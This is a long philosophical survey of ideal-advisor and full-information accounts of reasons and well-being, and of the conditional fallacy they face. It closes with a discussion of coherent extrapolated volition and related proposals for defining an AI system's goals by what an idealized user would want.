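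Loss aversion does not fully explain why A+ would recommend death for A. Suppose that A+ is used to a life worth 100, A's life is worth 30 and death is worth 0. From A+'s reference point, A's life is a loss of 70 and death is a loss of 100. Doubling both losses still leaves death worse. A+ will recommend death only by counting A's life as a loss from 100 while counting death as no loss. That is inconsistent, and a defender of the account can fairly say that an A+ who reasons without error would not do it. The account is harder to defend if A+ has come to think that only a magnificent life is worth living, since this may be a new value rather than an error.

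### Whether one mind could hold all the information

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati argued that the idea of a fully informed advisor may be incoherent. Kurt Norlin (1995) explains her argument in a review of the paper by contrasting ice cream flavours with ways of life. Someone can try liquorice and then peach without becoming a different sort of person. But a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness each require a certain character. To appreciate both fully, A+ would have to change character so completely that no independent personality would remain to prefer one life to the other.

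Sobel's amnesia procedure is meant to avoid this by letting A+ have the experiences at different times. Rosati's objection applies at the end of the procedure, when A+ has to compare the experiences. Rosati and Sobel both argue that, as Shemmer puts it, A+ would have to occupy conflicting points of view at once.

If A+ is impossible, the definition implies that everything is good for A, including a glass of petrol. On the standard theory of conditionals, a conditional is true if its antecedent holds in no possible world, so every conditional beginning "if A became A+" would be true. This problem would arise even if idealization did not change what is good for A.

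Norlin doubts that Rosati has proved so much, and thinks she shows only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine. He also notes that her argument concerns an A+ who knows everything about A's options, rather than one who knows as much as A is capable of knowing. Rosati's own two-tier account likewise begins from more ordinary conditions. Everyday experience gives Norlin some support, since a man who was callous in his youth and is now kind can compare the two lives, though his kindness probably affects the result. To make a comparison that his character didn't affect, he would need to have no character, and it is unclear why he would then prefer anything.

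### Whether an all-knowing advisor could deliberate

Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, argues that perfect rationality and complete knowledge are incompatible. His main target is Smith, who came to describe the idealized self as having all true beliefs. Baker's argument is:

1. Necessarily, if a perfectly rational person knows that they will do something, they cannot deliberate about whether to do it.
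2. Necessarily, any perfectly rational person can deliberate about some possible action.
3. Necessarily, an omniscient person knows, for every possible action, whether they will do it.
4. So nobody can be both perfectly rational and omniscient.

Baker refines the premises in two ways. People often know what they will do because they have decided to do it, and they can still deliberate about it. He therefore limits the first premise to knowledge from other sources, such as brain scans, the laws of nature or a reliable oracle. He also limits the premise to certainty. A writer may know from experience that he never finishes a paper without a deadline, and still sensibly consider whether to finish this one, because this time might be different. An omniscient person would be certain of everything they are going to do, and would have evidence for it besides their own decisions.

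Baker argues that an omniscient and rational person has to do what they know they will do. This answers a critic who could object that knowing what one will do doesn't mean having to do it. Suppose that A+ is going to take the train and is certain of this. A+ cannot choose to become less certain, because people do not control their beliefs directly and nobody rationally gives up a certainty. A rational person also cannot decide to stay at home while certain of taking the train. A+ therefore cannot decide to stay at home, so staying is not in A+'s power.

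Perhaps A+ could set the knowledge aside while deliberating, as a teacher ignores what she knows about her students' musical tastes when marking their essays. Baker answers that the teacher does this because it helps her reach the right mark. If A+'s deliberation defines the right answer, there is no independent right answer for A+ to reach by ignoring a fact. Teresa Robertson's suggestion that A+ needs only the relevant facts faces the same difficulty. Relevant facts are presumably those that bear on what A has reason to do, which the theory is trying to define.

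The advice model seems to avoid this problem better, since A+ only has to form a want about what A does. In the film example, A+ can want A to check the time without making any decision of its own. Baker replies that A+ has to know what A would do in every possible situation, including one in which A becomes ideal. Because A+ is the ideal A, this means knowing what A+ itself would do. If A+ lacks this knowledge, it cannot always advise A. Baker imagines that the only way to defeat an army of demons is for A to drink a potion that makes A ideal. If A+ does not know whether an ideal A would fight the demons or join them, it cannot advise A on whether to drink the potion.

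A theorist who settles for an almost perfect advisor must choose which imperfection to allow. A+ could be ignorant of its own future, be unable to control its motives through deliberation, or deliberate despite knowing the outcome. Baker sees no obvious way to say which failing is least serious, and advisors with different failings may disagree, so the theory again faces Sobel's problem of too many voices.

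Baker limits his conclusion to theories that explain all reasons for action by appeal to an idealized self. He takes no position on Railton's account of a person's good or on accounts of morality. If a theory explains only some reasons for action, its defenders can use the others to justify having the advisor ignore certain facts. Baker also concedes that his argument may not affect views like Brandt's, on which a desire only has to survive exposure to the facts, so A+ does not need to deliberate.

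### Why A should listen

Rosati's other argument assumes that A+ could exist and asks why A should defer to it. She thinks what is good for people must connect with what they care about. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, A+ needs empathy that the woman lacks, and A+ may then want her to be more tactful. The woman may be no more moved by this than a person who hates chocolate would be by the wishes of an imaginary self obsessed with it, and she might say that A+ is not really her.

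Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar idea behind desire-based accounts, that the goals used to judge a person's life should not be completely alien to that person. Johnson objected in 1999 that A may be unable to act on A+'s advice. Rosati's question remains even when A could easily follow the advice.

Rosati did not require A+ to be the same person as A in every ordinary sense. A+ might have authority if its point of view addresses the concerns that led A to want better information. The man with the petrol wants gin, so he has good reason to trust an A+ who also likes gin and knows what is in the bottle. It is less clear why he should trust an A+ who has acquired traits he finds repugnant.

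She also objected that full-information accounts identify people with their present motivations, although people may have ideals that conflict with those motivations, as when a coward wishes to be brave. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are part of a person's motivation, so the account can give them weight. This answers the complaint about ideals well, but it doesn't help the tactless woman if she has no wish to be kinder.

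Sušnik (2017), in *Ideal Self In Non-Ideal Circumstances*, asks why A's advisor has to be A's own idealized self, A+. An impartial stranger could do the job if what matters is knowing the facts and reasoning well. But if A+ is the right advisor because A+ is A, the reason to consult A+ gets weaker the more idealization changes A.

The word "advice" may make this problem look easier than it is. In *Some Advice for Moral Psychologists*, Wiland (2003) argues that Smith and Nomy Arpaly, who both use advice to explain reasons for action, have too simple a picture of how advice works. He recommends analysing advice before building a theory on it. For example, his case of the therapist and the couple shows that advisors may not want people to follow their advice.

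Smith can answer that his formula concerns what A+ wants A to do, and that advice is only a way of picturing this. Baker also reads him this way. But much of the formula's appeal comes from the comparison with advice. People take a friend's advice partly because the friend is on their side, and so far nothing in the definition of A+ ensures that A+ is on A's side.

### An advisor who cares about A

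The natural response is to require A+ to care about A for A's sake, which would exclude the A+ who enjoys seeing A work hard. Shemmer thinks defenders of the advice model were relying on something like this all along, since they hoped people would feel some goodwill towards their less informed selves.

Shemmer objects that the requirement makes the definition circular. To be benevolent towards someone is to aim at that person's well-being. So the definition becomes:

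*X is good for A if and only if A+, who wants what is good for A, would want A to have X.*

Nobody could apply this definition without already having some idea of what is good for A. A defender could answer that caring about someone is a familiar attitude that parents have towards their children without needing a theory of well-being. If caring is the more basic notion, the definition may not be circular.

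Even so, caring does not prevent most of the distortions. The A+ who has undergone a religious conversion may, out of love, want A to convert, and will want it more the more A+ loves A. An advisor can sincerely believe that death would be a mercy for A. Advisors of different ages can all care about A and still disagree. Concern for A corrects malice and indifference, but the main trouble in these cases is that idealization has changed A+'s view of what a good life is.

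An account of reasons can require A's idealized self, A+, to want only what is good for A. This is not circular if some other theory explains what is good for A. But if a mother truly wants to give her son a kidney, an A+ who wanted only what was good for her might wrongly advise her to keep it.

Shemmer considers a substitute that does not mention A's good. A+ may advise only what it could in principle justify to A, or to someone A reasonably trusts. This excludes the conversion, because A+ has no argument for it that A must accept, but Shemmer thinks it also excludes too much. Suppose A has eaten only chocolate ice cream, and A+ has tried vanilla and prefers it. Tasting vanilla caused A+ to prefer it, but A+'s preference is not a reason for A, who does not share it. A+ could justify advising vanilla only by showing that it serves some goal A already has. Shemmer concludes that the theory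 conflicts with ordinary judgments about well-being, and that we must reject one or the other.

One could reply that A likes nice food and would enjoy vanilla. Shemmer rejects this because desire-based accounts were supposed to explain what pleasure is, so they cannot take it for granted. That seems too strict, since whether A would enjoy something looks like an ordinary fact about A. But if A+ can appeal to A's liking for nice food, the advice rests on something A already wants and a fact about ice cream, so A+'s own preference for vanilla is no longer needed.

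In 2011, Steven Arkonovich argued that ideal-advisor accounts are prone to an error closely related to the conditional fallacy, and that they can avoid it only by accepting the basic motivation for deliberative accounts such as Williams's. He also defended deliberative accounts against the charge that they commit the conditional fallacy themselves. He thought that ideal-advisor accounts neither differ much from deliberative accounts nor improve much on them.

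The cases of distorted advice partly support him. The most reliable way to keep A+'s new values out of the advice is to make A+ start from what A already cares about, as Tubert does with unmotivated desires. Baker similarly says that the idealized self is a "fifth wheel" in theories on which people should do whatever would in fact satisfy their basic desires. But an advisor can still be useful when the person, like Robertson's Emma, cannot deliberate soundly at all.

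## Repairs that idealize less or not at all

Most of the problems so far come from how much A+ differs from A. An advisor who remembers a thousand lives may despise the one A has, and a fully informed filmgoer does not need a timetable. Some philosophers have therefore tried to change A less, or to let A decide which changes count. Others leave A unchanged and work with the wants A already has.

### Correcting only what bears on the choice

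Williams did not ask what a person would want if they knew everything, but what they could conclude "by a sound deliberative route" from their present motivations. Teresa Robertson brings out the conditional in this:

*A has a reason to do x only if, were A rational and informed about what is relevant to doing x, A could reach the conclusion to do x from the motivations A already has.*

Mark van Roojen's 2000 paper is subtitled *A Somewhat Less Idealized Account*. Joshua Gert's reply to Johnson, *Avoiding the Conditional Fallacy*, followed in 2002. Robertson notes that van Roojen's examples resemble the film times example. They count against requiring full information and full rationality, but not against a more modest requirement.

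A lot depends on which facts are relevant. The film's starting time is surely relevant to whether A should look it up, since anyone who already knows it doesn't need to. If the correction includes that fact, A's wish to check disappears as before, so the defender has to leave it out.

True information can mislead, so A may lack a reason even when some amount of it would motivate A. Suppose someone has put petrol in a bottle labelled "gin". If a man who wants a gin and tonic learns only that the label reads "gin", he will be even keener to drink what is in the bottle.

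A better rule would remove A's mistakes without filling the gaps in A's knowledge. If A is unsure whether the film starts at 7 or 9, A has made no mistake and already wants to check. If A is wrongly certain that it starts at 9, the rule removes that certainty without supplying the right time, so A would want to check in this case too. Similarly, the man who mistakes petrol for gin would stop believing that it is gin and would want to know what it is.

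This rule accounts well for reasons to find things out, but it misses the reasons people would discover by doing so. Someone who has never heard of the number 5 bus has made no mistake about it, so under the rule they have no reason to take it, even if it is the quickest way to the beach. Williams wanted to include such reasons. Sobel observes that the sound deliberation Williams had in mind may even need facts nobody has discovered yet.

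Even the smallest correction is too large for Robertson's Emma, because the pill that would cure her would torment anyone who can deliberate soundly at all. Robertson points out that it doesn't matter whether an improved Emma would still have the reason to take the pill, because Williams's condition fails if she would lack the motive.

The advice model gives the right answer, because Emma's idealized self can want the actual Emma to take the pill without having to take it herself. The pill's effect depends on the condition of the person who takes it, so it doesn't matter that the idealized self is clear-headed.

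Emma could even act on this reason. People sometimes reason badly and still end up moved by the right consideration, so muddled thinking might lead her to take the pill because it would cure her. That would satisfy Tubert's version of the explanation condition, which requires only that the consideration could motivate the agent. It would not satisfy Williams, who requires that the agent could come to be motivated by it through sound deliberation.

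### Talking to an advisor

Kate Manne leaves A's mind as it is and considers what A would be motivated to do after talking to an ideal advisor. According to Hyun, this advisor is only as rational as an actual human being could be, and is also virtuous, well disposed towards A and good at getting through to A. Such an advisor is unlikely to look down on A, as an idealized self who had experienced a thousand lives might.

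Besides the introvert whom any conversation exhausts, Hyun offers the counterexample of Mrs Prideful, who prides herself on her rationality. If she realizes that she is dealing with someone far more rational than she is, she becomes depressed and loses all her ordinary concerns. No actual person is that much more rational, so she lives a normal life. One day she is very hungry and obviously has a reason to eat a snack, but she would not want one after talking to an ideal advisor.

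Hyun thinks that Manne's very short conversations would not help, because Mrs Prideful becomes depressed at once. But on his own description, she becomes depressed only when the other person's superiority becomes clear to her, and an advisor who was good at getting through to her would presumably hide it. Remarking that she looks hungry, for example, would not reveal it. The introvert is a harder case, because although a note under the door might not tire her, it is doubtful whether reading one counts as a conversation.

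Hyun traces the problem to Manne's idea that a reason is a consideration the advisor could fittingly mention. The introvert's reason to call her friend is that she is lonely. Once the advisor is there to mention it, she is no longer lonely, so the advisor would be telling her something false. Hyun suggests reversing the explanation, so that reasoning with someone means helping them recognise a reason that can exist before anyone speaks. Smith's advisor also avoids the problem, because it only has wants about A and never has to be present.

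Manne's view implies that a callous husband may have no reason to stop beating his wife, which she thought was sad but true. Hyun is glad to avoid this conclusion. But his cases show only that a conversation can interfere with a motive. An internalist who drops the conversation from the view could still deny that the husband has a reason to stop.

### Letting the person choose the idealization

Connie Rosati proposed in 1996 that a person's own concerns should help decide which idealized self has authority over them. Her view, which Sobel discusses, is called two-tier internalism. The lower tier consists of "ordinary optimal conditions", the best conditions people can normally attain for thinking about what to care about. These presumably include being sober and rested and having time to think. The upper tier is some further idealization, such as full information. Rosati's requirement is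 roughly:

*What A would want for A's actual self under an idealization counts only if, in ordinary optimal conditions, A would care about the fact that A would want it.*

A does not have to care about the thing itself in ordinary conditions. Railton's traveller Lonnie may find clear fluids unappealing even when calm and rested. But he would care that a version of himself who understood dehydration wanted him to drink them, so that version has authority. He may well not care what he would want after an unwelcome religious conversion, or after coming to despise ordinary lives. Rosati's requirement therefore excludes many of the distorted advisors that the plain advice model allows.

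Rosati's condition can also exclude good idealizations. Someone raised to distrust doctors may not care, even under ordinary optimal conditions, what they would want if they understood medicine. Those informed wants could then never be used to determine what is good for them. Rosati could require ordinary optimal conditions to include enough information to remove the distrust, but each addition makes the conditions less ordinary. And since her condition is only necessary, it gives no way to choose between two idealizations that both meet it. For example, a person of 40 may care equally about what they would want with a lifetime's experience and what they would have wanted at 25.

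The lower tier is also a conditional, so the conditional fallacy could return there. A person who is anxious most of the time might, when calm, be impatient with their anxious self and ignore an advisor who recommends treating that self gently. The risk is smaller than with full information, because being well rested changes a person less than knowing everything would.

Sobel finds the proposal more plausible than Williams's own argument that sound deliberation requires knowing the facts, but he suspects that subjectivists should not adopt it. He thinks a person's wants determine their reasons but not what counts as sound deliberation. Otherwise a person could avoid an unwelcome fact simply by not caring about facts of that kind.

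### Keeping the person's present likings fixed

Lewis repaired the definition of fragility by supposing that something strikes the glass while the glass keeps the structure that makes it fragile. A full-information account could copy him:

*X is good for A if and only if A now has some basis for wanting, B, such that, if A were fully informed and kept B, the information and B would together cause A to want X for A as A actually is.*

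If B includes A's untrained palate, the expensive wine is no longer better for A. If B includes A's present values, an advisor cannot recommend a conversion merely because becoming informed happened to produce one. Keeping B fixed is not enough to preserve A's wish to look up the film times, because the information removes that wish without changing A's tastes. The formula needs its last words, borrowed from the advice model, to handle that case.

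Scientists can find out which structure matters in a glass, but somebody has to decide what goes into B for a person. Tubert comes closest to this repair, since her advisor keeps A's abilities and unmotivated desires fixed. But then information can do little to change what a person wants for its own sake, whereas Williams thought that vividly imagining a thing could change such desires.

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, interprets Williams's thought as a demand for coherence, on which someone disposed to be pleased when they imagine a thing as it is should also be disposed to bring it about when they can. This suggests a better candidate for B: what A is disposed to enjoy, whether or not A wants it yet. Information could then change A's wants without changing A's capacity for enjoyment. For example, someone who has never wanted pineapple may already be disposed to love its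 taste, whereas someone who can't tell two wines apart is not yet disposed to enjoy the better one more.

Even this version has trouble with tastes worth acquiring. A small child who is bored by stories without pictures may grow up to find novels among the best things in life. Learning to love them seems good for the child, and not only because it serves a liking the child has now. The account gets this right if B includes the likings the child could develop, but then a trained palate could also count as part of B, and the problem of the expensive wine returns.

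### Conceding too much

Contractualists in moral philosophy face a similar problem. They hold that right and wrong depend on what people would agree to under special conditions, usually with everyone better informed or more rational. Suikkanen argued that people who never coerced each other would not bother to forbid coercion. Southwood, in *Contractualism for Us as We Are*, doubts this, because a rule against torture can express the value of persons even where nobody is tempted to torture anyone. He is more worried by a simpler case, in which perfectly rational people would probably agree to settle their disputes by long discussions that include everyone. Real people often have no time for such discussions, and when they try them, the loudest participants tend to get their way.

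Southwood borrows the advice model with one change. A+ can want A to do something, but people cannot make an agreement on behalf of somebody else, so he has the idealized people decide how they themselves will live if they turn out to be like us. In the same way, someone might decide to take ibuprofen if they drink too much on Saturday.

Southwood then identifies an opposite mistake, the "concessional fallacy", in which a theory goes wrong because the imagined situation is too much like the real one. Suppose rich people ought to give a certain share of their income to people in dire need, but hardly any do. If the idealized people know that in our position they would not give that much, they may agree on a smaller share. Southwood answers that they should ask whether, in our position, they would still fail to give the full share after agreeing to. Most people would fail to bowl a cricket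 ball at 160 kilometres an hour even if they had agreed to, but many who give nothing now might give if they had agreed to.

Southwood thinks Smith's advisor avoids this version of the problem, because A+ can want A to give money even if A won't. His distinction also helps with the student who could revise for an exam but never will. If the student would revise after deciding to, their present unwillingness is no excuse. The distinction helps less with a squash player who could keep his temper but won't, since advising him to shake hands may still lead to him hitting the winner in the face with his racket.

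### Using the wants people already have

David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that wants make things good should correct those wants first, and Sobel answered with the ice-cream tasters. In 2001 Sobel had already set out what a good answer must do. It should not depend on whether A happens to want information, it should not also justify making A prudent or moral, and it should fit the subjectivist's general picture rather than be an exception added to save it.

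The comparison with tasters does well by these standards. A dirty palate spoils the test whether or not the taster minds, cleaning it doesn't create a preference for vanilla, and the taster's own response still decides the matter. But the comparison supports giving A only the information needed to appreciate the options, so it is a better argument for limited idealization than for Railton's A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and complete knowledge of the laws of nature.

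A more radical response is to stop idealizing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes theories about what A would want in special conditions from theories about the desires A actually has. The best known of the latter is the Humean theory of reasons, although scholars disagree about whether David Hume held it:

*If there is a reason for A to do x, then A has some desire that doing x would serve, and this desire is the source of the reason.*

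Mark Schroeder accepts a theory of this kind without adding that A would be motivated under ideal conditions. The theory still uses the word "would", but to describe the effects of the act, not an idealized version of A. If A wants to see the film, A has a reason to check when it starts. Emma has a reason to take the pill if clear thinking would help her get anything she wants. Mrs Prideful's hunger gives her a reason even if nobody talks to her first. The expensive wine serves no desire of someone who cannot taste the difference.

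The man with the petrol is a harder case. He wants gin, but he also wants to drink what is in the bottle, and drinking the petrol would satisfy that desire. Kriegel (2013) argues in *Justifying Desires* that having a desire is enough to give a person a prima facie reason, one that other considerations can defeat. If this applies to every desire, the man has such a reason to drink the petrol. A defender can avoid this result by counting only basic desires, which are desires for a thing itself rather than as a means to something else. His desire for gin then counts, but his desire to drink what is in the bottle does not.

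But basic desires can also be bad guides. The squash player wants to hit his opponent, and Sidgwick's angry man may want revenge for its own sake. A theory based on actual desires can imply that these people have stronger reasons to do something else, but it still gives the violent desire some weight. It also offers little to a person whose desires are too narrow for the life they could enjoy. Full-information accounts were attractive partly because they provided a way to criticise desires like these.

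The theory also conflicts with a common view of morality, as the encyclopedia explains. Suppose an act is wrong for someone only if they have a reason not to do it, and all reasons depend on actual desires. Then whether it was wrong for Hitler to order genocide depends on what he wanted. Idealizing his desires removes the difficulty only if everyone, whatever they wanted at first, would end up wanting the same things, as Smith hoped they would in *The Moral Problem*.

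### Smith's change of mind

Smith now thinks the book was wrong about what makes a desire for something for its own sake open to criticism. He retracts his argument that ideal reasoners' basic desires would converge as their beliefs about what is desirable improved, but he keeps the advice model.

He explains the failure with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Both are excellent reasoners, and each examines the other's premises and rejects them on grounds that satisfy him. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, and their desires differ accordingly. To say which of them has reasoned from bad premises, Smith would need to know what is really desirable. But the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to determine what is desirable, so Smith cannot use what is desirable to identify the ideal reasoners.

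Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. An agent forms beliefs about how to get what it wants and acts on them, and some agents do this better than others, just as some parasites are better than others at living off a host. An ideal agent does what it has most reason to do, and does it robustly, meaning that its success doesn't depend on luck. Its success is fragile if its desires today could lead it to wreck its plans for tomorrow, or if other agents could easily stop it. Smith argues that success is more robust if ideal agents all want everyone to have the abilities they need to learn things and satisfy their desires, and want not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities.

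These shared wants give everyone moral reasons to help and not to interfere. A person's other reasons depend on whatever they happen to want for its own sake, provided their desires fit together and they know how to satisfy them. Smith used to think it was a problem if such desires were arbitrary, but he now thinks their arbitrariness lets people choose how to live. His view of most of what a person does with their life is now somewhat closer to the theories that use actual desires.

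A Humean could object that being thwarted by other people is bad luck and not a fault in the agent. It is certainly safer to pursue one's plans in a community of helpful agents, but it is less obvious that someone who doesn't want to help is therefore worse at being an agent. Smith defers the argument that his account of an ideal agent is the best one.

The new ideal agents live among other ideal agents, so they are even further from ordinary people than the old ones, and presumably don't need door locks. Smith can accept this because A's ideal self, A+, still advises A about A's own world. He also gives a case that favours following A+'s advice over copying A+. A+ would eat an apple and not a chocolate, because the apple brings more pleasure in the long run. But A can resist the chocolate only through a painful effort of self-control, such as pinching himself. Suppose the apple is worth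 10 and the chocolate 6. If the effort takes away 2, A+ wants A to make the effort and eat the apple. If it takes away 5, A+ wants A to have the chocolate. If A copied A+, he would eat the apple however painful the effort.

### Jackson's three drugs

In the same journal issue, Frank Jackson (2024), in *The Moral Problem: A Correction to the Key Thought*, objects to the requirement of full information in Smith's book. In his example, a doctor, Jane, is treating a patient, John, for a serious but not life-threatening disease. She has three drugs, called red, white and blue. She is practically certain that one of red and blue would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but she cannot find out which in time. White would very likely give him a partial cure. In fact, red is the complete cure.

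Suppose that a complete cure is worth 10, a partial cure 8 and John's death −100, and treat the partial cure as certain.

| Drug | If red is the cure | If blue is the cure | Average, at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | −100 | −45 |
| White | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Blue | −100 | 10 | −45 |

Jackson thinks Jane ought to give John the white drug. But if she had all the relevant information, she would want to give him the red one, so on Smith's account red is the right drug. Her reason to play safe depends on her ignorance, so full information would remove that reason. The advice model does not help here unless the advisor treats Jane's ignorance as part of her circumstances. An advisor who knows that the red drug is the cure, and cares only about how things turn out for John, will want Jane to give it to him.

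Some philosophers accept that Jane ought to give red, although she can't know it. Jackson argues that Smith's account then has trouble explaining motivation. A conscientious doctor would give white, and not just for fear of the medical authorities. The obvious explanation is that she believes it is the right thing to do. On Smith's account, that means she believes she would want to give white if she were fully informed. But Jane knows that if she were fully informed, she would want to give red or blue.

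Smith's 2024 paper gives a way to conclude that Jane should give white. He separates objective reasons, which depend on all the facts, from subjective ones. Jane's subjective reasons depend on the value her ideal self puts on each outcome, weighted by how likely Jane thinks that outcome is, as in the last column of the table. A+ then judges only the outcomes, and Jane's own beliefs settle which act is best. Jackson denies that distinguishing two senses of "ought" is all there is to say about Jane. He thinks people who disagree about what she ought to do are disagreeing about ethics, not about how to use a word.

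Jackson proposes dropping the requirement of full information. If the ideal Jane reasons well from the evidence that the actual Jane has, she wants to give white. By the same standard, someone who doesn't know when the film starts should look it up. But the standard also implies that the man who wants a gin and tonic should drink the petrol if he has good evidence that his bottle contains gin. Jackson can say that the man ought to do this, given what he knows, but Williams denied that the man had any reason to drink it.

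## AI goals defined by what an idealized user would want

Several proposals would have an AI system do what its user would want with better information. Such a system often has to act without knowing which option is best, like Jackson's doctor, who has to choose a drug for a patient without knowing which one is the cure. If one of these proposals commits the conditional fallacy, the mistake matters more than it would in a philosopher's definition, because the system will act on it.

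### Fred and the two boxes

The most ambitious proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which Eliezer Yudkowsky meant as a goal for an AI far more intelligent than people. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he explains the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not really help him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A but his "volition" is box B, since he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was.

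This follows the example model, because it infers what Fred wants from what an informed Fred would choose. It gives the right answer here, since knowing where the diamond is doesn't change which box is worth having. But suppose Fred asks to look inside the boxes before he chooses. An informed Fred wouldn't want to look, so a helper who followed the example model strictly would refuse. Yudkowsky doesn't draw this conclusion. He says a helper could let Fred look, advise him to ask for box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A.

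An AI can also reduce the problem. Fred needs to look in the boxes only because he has to choose between them, and an AI that knows where the diamond is can give him box B. Someone whose AI buys the film ticket and tells them when to leave doesn't need to look up the film times. Wants that depend on the user's ignorance still matter when the user has to act alone or wants to understand something.

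Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act on the extrapolated volition of all humankind, which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and were more the people we wished we were. Knowing more covers cases like the diamond, and thinking faster covers mistakes of reasoning. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate setup of ropes and sticks might prefer a simpler method after another week's thought. The AI also has to model how people would influence one another as they developed, since people don't grow up in isolation.

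Making people more like who they wish they were changes more than their information. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says Steve must be stopped from hurting people, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Williams objected that making the idealized person, A+, kinder assumes a conclusion that needs an argument. Yudkowsky partly avoids this objection because Fred himself wishes to be kinder, but his method would not correct a murderer without that wish in the same way.

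Yudkowsky expected some extrapolations to be unreliable and distinguished several ways this could happen. "Spread" is unpredictability in what the extrapolated person would want. "Muddle" is inconsistency, as when someone would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the actual person, who would readily agree with the explanation at a short distance but find it incomprehensible at a long one.

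The greater the distance, the less the AI should act on positive wishes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, though it probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

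This caution gives some protection against distorted advice. If becoming informed converted A+ to a religion, A+'s wish to convert A would count for little, because A would not see the point of converting. The protection is weaker when A+ objects to something. Yudkowsky gives distant selves a strong power to warn people against what they would "predictably regret", but a person may never become the self who would regret it. For example, someone who would despise detective novels after reading all of them may only ever read twenty.

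### What people would want the AI to do

A later restatement of the proposal is closer to the advice model. Arbital's online reference article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* says that the AI would do roughly what "currently existing humans would want" it to do if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as it could, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. The AI would act only to the extent that most people, extrapolated this way, would predictably want the same things. The article recommends this goal only for designers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal, and not for the first advanced AI anyone builds.

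A want about what the AI should do already concerns someone else's conduct, as advice does. The same idea appears in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, where Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and Yudkowsky asks what AI Fred's extrapolated volition would want. The extrapolated Fred would be an expert, but he would be choosing an AI for the world the real Fred has to live in.

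Still, this wording leaves open whether the AI should do what an idealized self, A+, would want done for A+ or what A+ would want done for the actual person, A. These might differ, and the earlier examples show why that matters.

| The AI's goal | Film times | Wine | Biscuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what A+ would do | Doesn't look them up | Buys the expensive bottle | Buys a packet |
| Do what A+ would want it to do for A+ | Doesn't look them up | Buys the expensive bottle | Buys a packet |
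| Do what A+ would want it to do for A | Tells A when the film starts | Buys the cheap bottle | Leaves biscuits off the order |

The first two goals lead to the same mistakes, so it isn't enough to make the AI the one who acts. The goal also has to say that the AI is acting for A as A actually is. In Arbital's main example, a friend asks for orange juice, but there is only lemonade in the refrigerator, and you bring lemonade because your friend would want that if they knew. Knowing what is in the refrigerator doesn't change your friend's taste in drinks, so all three goals give the same result and the example doesn't help us choose between them.

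Other examples in the article suggest that the AI should serve people as they are. According to the article, it would be unhelpful to give vegetarians pepperoni pizza on the grounds that it would taste best to them. In another example, a person prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI could help by working out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular. If the answer varied wildly with how someone explained this to them, the article recommends a simpler approach, such as letting them pick their own toppings. This is a good way to limit the conditional fallacy, because it abandons the idealized answer when the process of informing the person seems to be creating it. However, it doesn't catch a process that changes the person the same way every time, as learning about wine might.

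Arbital also offers extrapolated volition as a theory of what "right" means. On this theory, what a speaker calls right depends on the extrapolated volition of their brain as it is when they speak. Changing the brain would not change what was right, so an AI could not make murder right by making people like it. This stops the AI from changing the starting point, but the extrapolation itself can still change the person. The wine drinker's present brain would still acquire a refined palate on the way to becoming A+.

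### A parliament of idealized selves

In 2013, Muehlhauser and crazy88 compared coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) with ideal-advisor accounts. They treated CEV as a way for an AI to estimate what people value, so they thought it could tolerate some errors that would refute a definition. They focused on extrapolating a single person, which they called Personal CEV, because extrapolating humanity might require at least a partial solution to the single-person case.

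Whether the errors are tolerable depends partly on whether they cancel out and whether anything can correct the estimate. Errors due to the conditional fallacy tend not to cancel out, because full information regularly removes wants that depend on ignorance. If an AI's goal is to do whatever the procedure recommends, the estimate works much like a definition for that AI. Muehlhauser and crazy88 cite an account by Tarleton in which the AI would extrapolate people's volition once and act on the result.

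People could check the result before the AI acts on it. Arbital suggests that one person might look at it and tell the AI only to proceed or stop. But it also gives the example of ancient Greeks who build such a system and are horrified that the future it recommends has no glorious deaths in battle. A veto by actual people could prevent a disaster, but it could also block an improvement they could not yet appreciate.

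Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggested handling disagreements among a person's idealized selves with a parliament, an idea they took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate versions of the person that started at different ages and developed along different paths. Some of these versions would then vote on choices and trade with one another.

Trading can sometimes avoid the need for a common scale. Suppose the idealized self aged 25 gains 4 points if A goes to sea instead of taking an office job, and 1 point if A later retires to a city instead of a village. The idealized self aged 65 gains 3 points from the office job and 6 from the village. Tossing a coin for each question would give the younger self an expected 2.5 points and the older 4.5. If they agree on the sea and the village, the younger gets 4 and the older gets 6, so both prefer the trade. Doubling all the older self's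 numbers would not change that, since each self compares the trade only with its own alternatives. But if the career were the only question, they would have nothing to trade, and the result would depend on how many seats each had.

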